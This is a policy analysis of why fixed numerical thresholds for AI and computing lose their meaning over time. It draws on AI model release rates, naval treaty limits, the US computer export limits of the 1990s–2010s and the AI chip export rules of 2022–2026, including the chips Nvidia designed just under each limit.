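In 2026, leading AI companies each released a new top model about every two or three months. OpenAI's current model was GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, GPT-6 Astra in mid-September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Google briefly moved faster, and Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026). Some releases lower prices more than they add abilities. Neon, for example, roughly matched the best coding agents at about half the cost per task.

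Chip generations last longer. NVIDIA introduced new data-centre designs in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, an average of one every two years. The interval may be shrinking, since AIMultiple reports that AMD plans new series for 2027 and 2028 after its 2026 chips. Developers keep using older chips for some time, and Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

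The Remote Labor Index shows how much AI agents can improve in about a year. Researchers give agents real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and count how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, more than sixteen times the earlier rate.

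Success also depends on whose standard applies. In the same month, Epoch AI tried six recent models on its staff's work, and none did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

### Whether armed forces move as fast

These rates all describe civilian technology. Major weapons take far longer. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that the Pentagon's largest programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) set targets for signing contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Even the three-month target, which covers only signing the contract, is about as long as the interval between one leading AI model and the next.

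The Pentagon wants to get commercial AI much sooner. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A month earlier the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The 30-day target is for supplying software, and meeting it would not put a new model into a weapon.

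The British government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average. Combat drives this pace, and much of the change has little to do with AI. Each side alters its radios when the other learns to jam them, and in 2024 Russian units began controlling drones through long optical fibres, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

AI has helped drones hit their targets in the last part of the flight, when jamming is often worst. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Washington think tank CSIS reports that software that steers a drone to a chosen target raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian developers train small models for this task and run them on cheap chips inside the drone. The training compute of frontier models is therefore a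 poor measure of progress in these weapons. Efficiency gains may carry over better, since distillation and better data can help small models too.

People who expect military use to lag point first to testing. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before fielding and new checks after changes to the system. Testing takes time even for ordinary software. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its automatically scored tasks on a new model, and the results may still be unclear, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a 30-day target, one such evaluation could use up half the time, and the military would still need to connect the model to sensors and teach operators when to distrust it.

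Production can also cause delays. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. According to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds by the deadline.

Armed forces have sometimes moved quickly when adding software to equipment they already had. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and analysts were using its first algorithms in the Middle East by that December. Replacing a model should take less time than installing the first one, because the data links and trained users are already in place. Armed forces also don't need a contract with a leading company to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

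Some parts of military technology lag further behind new AI models than others. Aircraft and ships still change over decades, and testing will probably keep new models out of most weapons for longer than 30 days. The software in a drone already in service can change within weeks, especially in a war, when commanders accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. Slow weapons programmes therefore do little to keep a threshold that measures software from going out of date, because an army can replace the software while keeping the weapon.

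The table extends current rates over one, five and ten years. Rows with a yearly growth factor show the number of doublings, and the others show the number of releases, generations, updates or completed programmes. The ten-year figures are extrapolations, not forecasts, particularly for training compute, where growth may slow as early as 2027. For algorithmic efficiency, the 80 per cent interval is 10 to 56 doublings in a decade.

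| What changes | Growth per year | Doubling time or interval | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | 2.3 | 12 | 23 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 17 | 33 |
| Task length (trend since 2023) | 6.9× | 131 days | 2.8 | 14 | 28 |
| Chip performance (16-bit) | 1.62× | 17 months | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
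| Leading models from one company | – | 2–3 months | 4–6 | 20–30 | 40–60 |
| Chip generations from one company | – | 1–2 years | 0.5–1 | 2.5–5 | 5–10 |
| Drone updates in Ukraine | – | 6 weeks | 9 | 43 | 87 |
| Major US weapon programme, start to first capability | – | 12 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

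## How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The most obvious reason a threshold goes out of date is that the quantity it measures grows. A threshold can also fail because designers build products that stop just short of it, because developers get the same capability from something the rule doesn't count, or because the unit of measurement no longer fits the technology. Warship designers built up to a limit in the 1920s. The United States ran into the other three problems when it limited exports of fast computers in the 1990s and early 2000s.

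### When the technology passes the number

Suppose a rule covers AI models trained with more computing than a fixed threshold, which its drafters set well above anything in use. At first the rule covers nothing. As training runs grow, it comes to cover the largest model, then all the leading models, and eventually the models that small companies train for everyday purposes.

How long this takes depends on two figures. Let *m* be the margin, meaning how many times higher the threshold is than today's level, and let *g* be the factor by which that level grows each year. After *t* years the level has grown by *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, so it reaches the threshold when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *m*. Taking logarithms gives

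*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*.

The table applies this to the growth rates of training compute and of single chips.

| Growth per year | Tenfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (training compute) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.62× (chip performance) | 4.8 years | 14.3 years |

Each extra factor of ten in the margin adds the same amount of time, so a generous margin helps less than one might expect. Even if training compute grew only 4.5× a year, towards the low end of current estimates, a thousandfold margin would last 4.6 years.

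A fixed threshold is useful from the date when the most advanced models reach it until the date when ordinary models do, after which the rule covers things that nobody meant to control. The formula gives the first date if "today's level" means the level of the most advanced model, and the second if it means that of an ordinary one. If ordinary models use a hundredth of the training compute of the most advanced ones, and compute for both grows 5× a year, the useful period lasts 2.9 years wherever the drafters put the threshold.

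A fixed threshold loses part of its margin before the treaty takes effect. Training compute would grow about 17-fold over the median wait of 21 months between an agreed text and entry into force, and about 1,600-fold over the Chemical Weapons Convention's much longer wait. Chip performance would grow about 2.3-fold and 9-fold over the same periods.

The same formula gives the longest tolerable interval between revisions. If each revision restores a margin of *m*, the next one has to take effect within ln *m* / ln *g* years, which is 17 months for training compute and a tenfold margin. Any delay between choosing a number and applying it shortens this interval, so an amendment that took 21 months to enter into force would lose its tenfold margin before it applied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that regulators review such thresholds at least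 once a year. At current growth, a training compute threshold reviewed yearly would need a margin of at least fivefold, even if each new number applied immediately.

### Building up to the limit

Once a rule sets a numerical limit, a product just below it is legal and almost as good as one just above it. Designers aim just below the limit, buyers accept the result, and the rule ends up separating products that barely differ.

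The Washington Naval Treaty set a limit on cruisers that navies then built up to. The official text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), records that the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed it in February 1922 and deposited their ratifications in August 1923. The treaty barred new warships other than battleships and aircraft carriers from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 8 inches. Most existing cruisers were smaller than that. The main navies then built one class after another at or near 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, since a navy that chose smaller cruisers risked meeting stronger ones at sea. The limit stopped cruisers from growing further but encouraged navies to build larger ones than before.

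Japan exploited a different threshold with its small carrier *Ryūjō*. The treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, according to a U.S. Navy history, but a ship counted as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan therefore planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, which would not count toward the allowance, and began building it in November 1929.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) closed this gap before *Ryūjō* was finished. It counted any ship designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft as a carrier, whatever its displacement, and banned guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. Eight years after the first treaty, the drafters replaced a parameter definition with a functional one. *Ryūjō* entered service in 1933 with room for 48 aircraft. By 1936, after modifications,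 it displaced about 10,400 tons, more than the threshold that had shaped its design.

Chip designers can exploit a gap like this much faster than shipbuilders, who needed years. Nvidia, for example, quickly adapted its chips for China to stay within American export limits.

### Getting the same capability another way

A limit on one quantity makes its substitutes more attractive. The Washington treaty's limits on battleships led navies to scrap many of them, but according to the U.S. Navy history, the limits also encouraged countries to convert some unfinished or surplus hulls into aircraft carriers.

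Developers have several substitutes for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can improve a model's results by using more inference compute, for example by having the model generate many answers and choosing the best. They can also distil a large model into a smaller one. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. An army that fine-tuned a civilian model to recognise vehicles might therefore use only a hundredth of the compute needed to reach a threshold that counted only the army's own training.

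The most general substitute is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes *k* times as much training compute as the threshold, so the rule covers it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the capability drops below the threshold after ln *k* / ln *a* years. At the best guess of a tenfold fall each year, a rule with a tenfold safety margin would miss the capability after one year. Efficiency gains are so uncertain that this could take from seven months to more than three years.

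The same number can therefore become too strict and too lax at once. Growth in training compute brings ordinary models above it, while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this as a possible dilemma for regulators. Lowering the threshold as fast as efficiency improves would keep it at the same level of capability, but efficiency gains can also be a reason to raise it. A falling threshold would cover more and more developers, many with small budgets. Changes in society's ability to defend itself also matter, so regulators might need to lower the threshold at most as fast as efficiency improves.

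### The American limits on computer exports

From the early 1990s, the United States tried to keep a threshold for computer speed up to date while ordinary computers improved very quickly. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to certain countries, because governments could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Speed was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated this figure from a computer's design, using a formula called composite theoretical performance, instead of timing the machine on real work.

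*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992. Even then, raising it took some diplomacy. When the United States proposed 2,000 MTOPS under an agreement with Japan in 1993, Japan protested and accepted only 1,500.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies faced no limit, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were almost impossible. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel. From 1996 on, the table shows the limit for this tier, with the lower limit for military buyers in brackets. The dates from 1999 to 2002 are announcement dates. From 2006 the government used a new unit, the weighted teraflop (WT).

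| Date | Limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7× |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000) | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500) | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (12,500) | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2× |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | New unit |
| June 2011 | 1.5 WT | 2.0× |
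| July 2012 | 3.0 WT | 2.0× |
| August 2014 | 8.0 WT | 2.7× |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, an average of about twofold a year, but the increases were very uneven. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose five times in thirty months.

Without these increases, the rule would soon have covered household goods. In 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 limit. Controls on mass-market goods are also hard to enforce, as the Commerce Department acknowledged in *High Performance Computers* (2002). Some old figures remained, including a limit of 6 MTOPS for the most restricted countries, which was roughly the performance of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. Officials revising the regulations in 2006 also found a 500 MTOPS figure that was based on a 1993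 decision and that their predecessors had repeatedly overlooked while raising the others.

### Congress adds a waiting period

Congress slowed the increases with a defence law in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above a certain performance level to a third-tier country, and if another department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers sold similar computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

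This wait was long compared with the margins officials chose. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains how officials arrived at a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The computer industry expected an eight-processor machine with a performance of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above that level.

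That margin was 8 per cent. If the performance of widely available machines doubled every year, as the limit did, the margin would last less than six weeks. Over a 180-day wait, performance would rise by about 40 per cent.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the new licence limit into the regulations in October 2000, but the matching notification level of 28,000 MTOPS did not take effect until 28 February 2001. By then President Clinton had already announced the next notification level, 85,000 MTOPS. Congress had meanwhile cut the waiting period for such changes to 60 days, so the higher level took effect on 20 March, twenty days after the previous one.

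The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 was a mistake in the other direction. The administration justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available within months, and named ten companies as producers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from the industry, which wanted a higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

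### Clusters, and a measure that stopped working

By this time, buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. The Commerce Department's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. When the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, a buyer could assemble two and a half times that much computing power from machines that needed no licence. An Indian research centre had built such a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

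Experts and officials disagreed about how well clusters could replace a large computer. Experts told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users without a manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control effectively. Both views could be right for different kinds of work, since some problems divide easily among many computers and others need constant communication between processors.

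MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single computer. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate (the number of cycles per second) and did not account for how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. It also counted calculations with short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to do in large quantities for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate a computer's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. But the formula arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and are particularly useful for military research.

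Raising the limit could not fix this problem, because the formula rated a lot of ordinary equipment higher than some of the important vector machines. Any limit high enough to release that equipment would also release those machines.

Officials knew about the weakness long before they replaced the measure. In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. But the 1997 law referred to composite theoretical performance, and in 2002 the Commerce Secretary said dropping the measure would require changing the law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

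### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulations need. It then gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

APP = 0.9*V* + 0.3*N*.

Here *V* and *N* are the peak speeds of a computer's vector and non-vector processors, in trillions of operations per second, and the result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The 0.75 WT limit covered vector machines faster than about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and non-vector machines faster than 2.5 trillion.

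Changing the measure took about two years. US departments ran tests in 2004, the United States proposed the formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005, and its members agreed to it that December. President Bush reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect in April.

The new measure also relaxed the controls. Of the 29 computers the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer have needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The auditors could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the alternatives, because the departments had not documented their steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the figure took account of Chinese clusters already on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

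APP soon needed revising as well. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to double the limit to 1.5 WT. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put many of that meeting's other decisions into American law but postponed this one because the President had not yet reported to Congress. He did so in February 2011, and the increase took effect for American exporters that June, eighteen months after every member had accepted it (Federal Register, 2011).

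Later changes were quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised the limit again about seven months after the members agreed. The next increase, from 3.0 to 8.0 WT, took under nine months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributed it to processors with four, eight or more cores, each able to calculate separately. The Federal Register (2016) records another increase in September 2016.

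APP has its own weakness because it does not count calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Its designers excluded these calculations because counting them made ordinary computers look more dangerous than they were. The exclusion mattered little in 2006, but AI chips now do much of their work with such short numbers, so a limit based on APP could miss much of what makes these chips powerful.

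### What the revisions left out

These increases kept the limit above the performance of ordinary computers but did not tie it to any particular danger. The computing power needed to design a weapon does not rise when faster computers go on sale. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. A government report in 2001 concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers find gaps in their programmes. The limit for China had been 85,000 MTOPS since January of that year.

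Defence officials told GAO that the government had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The President's reports to Congress also contained little about military uses. The August 2000 report covered 22 applications, although an earlier study for the government had listed 172 that ran on computers within the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the January 2001 increase for the same omission.

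Officials may have chosen reasonably, because once anyone can buy a computer of a given speed, requiring a licence for that speed mostly burdens sellers. But regular revision can keep a threshold workable while the rule serves less and less of its original purpose. The parties to a treaty on military AI would face the same choice if a dangerous capability became available on ordinary equipment.

### Why a number that ages can still be useful

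A threshold can be worth having even if it does not last forever. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some supporters of MTOPS accepted its flaws but argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. It gave companies and officials a common standard, and the government could raise it as computers improved.

The evidence from 2002 partly supports them. The 85,000 MTOPS limit still had some effect, because the faster servers expected to make it pointless had hardly appeared. Clusters were a poor substitute in some kinds of work. Even when officials approved a sale, the licence let the government set conditions on where the buyer kept the computer and how it could be used.

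In practice the controls were weaker than this suggests. The Commerce Department received 16 applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, including six for China. American officials were supposed to check how buyers used the computers, but about 700 checks in China were overdue by January 2002. Some of those were for computers that the government no longer considered advanced enough to control, so inspectors still had work left over from the old thresholds after the limit had risen.

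The value of delay depends on what a rule is for. In its reply to the 2006 audit, the Defense Department pointed out that computers last three to six years and that many exported machines were already becoming obsolete. If the aim is to keep a rival a few years behind, this is a good argument for raising the threshold over time. Fast growth makes the delay more valuable, because on current trends a developer three years behind has less than a hundredth of the leader's training compute. GAO replied that a computer the United States no longer finds useful could still have a significant military use elsewhere. If the aim is to prevent a specific capability, such as a better nuclear warhead, a rising threshold only postpones it.

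Arms treaties can have either aim, and a few years may be enough for some purposes. The Washington treaty's limits lasted until the end of 1936 and saved the signatories the cost of many battleships. A temporary limit on military AI might likewise give governments time to develop better inspections or agree on a functional definition. It would help most if it took effect soon after they agreed on it, since a threshold that becomes outdated during ratification gains them no time.

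Drafters can choose how long a limit should last and then calculate how far above current levels to set it. For example, to stay above ordinary chips for the five years between CCW review conferences, a limit on chip performance would need to start at about 11 times their current level. A limit on training compute would need to start at about 3,000 times the level of ordinary models. If the best models used 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, even they would take more than two years to reach the limit, and it would restrict nobody until then.

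## AI chip export thresholds, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and changed the restrictions nine times over the next four years. Nvidia, the main seller, repeatedly responded to new limits by making chips that stayed just within them. But several of the changes came from shifts in American policy, and three of them loosened the rules, so without knowing what caused the revisions, we can't infer much from their number about whether a numerical threshold for AI can last.

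### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

TPP = operations per second (trillions) × bit length.

If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. BIS follows manufacturers in counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it ignores the doubled speeds they advertise for data containing many zeros.

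Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations, which puts different formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both figures give a TPP of 4,992. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that TPP applies to a single chip and that the bureau still uses Adjusted Peak Performance for computers that combine many.

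Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The area includes all logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, even those the manufacturer has switched off. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
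| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,600 | 20,800 | About 2,400 | 8.7 |

AMD builds the MI325X from a dozen smaller pieces of silicon, so its area is an estimate of their combined area. Its speed is also rounded, and AMD's more exact figure gives a TPP of about 20,900.

### October 2022: two conditions

The first rule covered a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS included the data-exchange condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists 21 October as the date new chip controls took effect.

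Both limits closely matched the A100, which was 4 per cent above the first limit and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. The government had already told Nvidia by letter in August that it needed a licence to sell the A100 or its faster successor, the H100, to China. The rule turned a restriction on specific products into a general definition.

The restrictions covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one of them. By early November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was an H100 with the same change. It was legal to sell even though its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the limit.

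Slower links made training less efficient, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had arranged the work so that the chips calculated while data moved between them. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

### October 2023: density replaces link speed

BIS took a year to respond. In its October 2023 rule, it wrote that it had learned chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed condition, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence at any link speed.

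BIS also changed the threshold's unit of measurement. Companies had complained that the first rule didn't define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS developed the TPP formula with its technical advisers. The new text had errors too. In one reply, BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the link-speed limit, although the new limits didn't include one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected mistakes in the October 2023 rules the following April.

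Once BIS dropped the link speed threshold, a buyer might have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones, so BIS added a threshold for performance density. Cutting an A100 into three equal parts would give three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, far below 4,800, but the new rule would still cover them because each would have the A100's density of 6.0.

| Treatment of data-centre chips | TPP | Performance density |
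|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

In the notification band, a seller had to tell BIS before exporting to China and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it could go ahead. If an A100 were cut into four, each piece would have a TPP of 1,248, too low for the rule to cover at any density.

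Reports of three new Nvidia chips for China appeared in early November 2023, before the rule took effect on the 17th. Each avoided both the licence requirement and the notification band. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density below 3.2. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.14. The L2 was denser, but its TPP of about 1,540 was under the 1,600 minimum. Nvidia made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 but disabled much of the computing circuitry, which lowered both TPP and density.

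The rule still cut the TPP of the most powerful data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence by 85 per cent, from 15,832 to 2,368. The H20 was much better for inference, though, than you would expect from its TPP. A language model has to read its weights from memory to generate each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

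BIS wanted to avoid covering more and more ordinary consumer products over time, so it exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, already had a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth of its computing units disabled and a TPP of around 4,700. The next generation's Chinese card, the RTX 5090 D, had a TPP of about 4,750. As one would expect with an unchanging threshold, a limit meant for AI data centres began to restrict gaming hardware.

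### Memory chips and a worldwide rule

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that manufacturers place next to an AI processor. BIS set the threshold at 2 GB/s per square millimetre, using another density measure, the data a stack can move each second divided by its area. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change as an apparent attempt to prevent loopholes.

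Nvidia released no new chip in response, because the rules targeted the foreign memory that Chinese companies such as Huawei needed for their own AI processors. The H20 stayed on sale because its memory was already part of the finished product. The rules took effect at once, with a few weeks' grace for some requirements, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. But the warning had come much earlier, and Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling memory since the summer.

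Six weeks later, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced a control on the weights of some AI models. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would each have been limited to about 790 million TPP over three years, or roughly 50,000 H200s. The rule used TPP, originally a measure of a single chip, to set limits for whole countries.

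The next day BIS published a further rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Investigators had found that a Taiwanese factory had made processor parts that ended up in Huawei's products, so BIS told factories to presume that any advanced chip needed a licence unless they could show otherwise, for example by showing that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that number rises automatically to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Few thresholds have their own timetable, but this one's increase of about 7 per cent a year is very slow by the standards of AI chips. In February BIS (2025) had to correct the licence table in this rule as well.

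Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) treats these rules as one series that began under one president and continued under the next. But in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce one of them, the Diffusion Rule.

### April 2025: a limit set by letter

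The H20 had been on the market for more than a year when the government restricted it. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. They told AMD the same about the MI308, its own chip for China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and commitments that it could no longer use.

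BIS set the new limits in letters to companies, without publishing a rule. Outsiders learned of them from company filings and press reports, which put the maximum memory speed at 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia then prepared the RTX 6000D, a data-centre card with cheaper memory that reportedly ran at 1,398 GB/s. It also replaced its gaming card for China with a version that had slower memory, down from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s.

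The table shows how far the main Nvidia chips for China stayed below the nearest limit.

| Chip | Introduced or reported | Nearest limit | Chip's figure | Distance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Nov 2022 | 600 GB/s links | 400 | 33% |
| H800 | Mar 2023 | 600 GB/s links | 400 | 33% |
| H20 | Nov 2023 | 2,400 TPP | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Nov 2023 | 3.2 density | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | Nov 2023 | 1,600 TPP | About 1,540 | 4% |
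| RTX 4090 D | Dec 2023 | 4,800 TPP | About 4,700 | 2% |
| RTX 5090 D | Jan 2025 | 4,800 TPP | About 4,750 | 1% |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Aug 2025 | 1,400 GB/s memory | 1,344 | 4% |
| RTX 6000D | Summer 2025 | 1,400 GB/s memory | 1,398 | 0.1% |

The RTX 6000D met the American limit almost exactly but sold poorly. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying it, because Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips.

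By then the United States had reversed its decision on the H20. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the government would grant licences for the chip, which had not changed since April. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

### January 2026: a line drawn around two chips

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The resulting rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January and took effect the same day. BIS had previously reviewed licence applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. Under the new rule, it would review them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

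The rule gives two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1 per cent below the first limit, and a memory speed of about 6,000 GB/s, 8 per cent below the second. Nvidia's next data-centre chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS set the TPP limit just above the best chip it was willing to let companies export, though almost any number between 21,000 and 36,000 would have separated these products.

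Judging by its earlier chips, Nvidia could have designed a new one with a TPP of 20,999, just under the limit. The rule prevents this by requiring that a qualifying chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, a condition unrelated to performance. In practice, the parameter definition works like a list of existing products, much as the INF Treaty listed existing missiles by name. Companies can't design new products to fit such a list, but somebody has to rewrite it when the listed products go out of production.

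Shipments of a chip product to China also can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, so the limit rises and falls with American sales. Military buyers remain excluded, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

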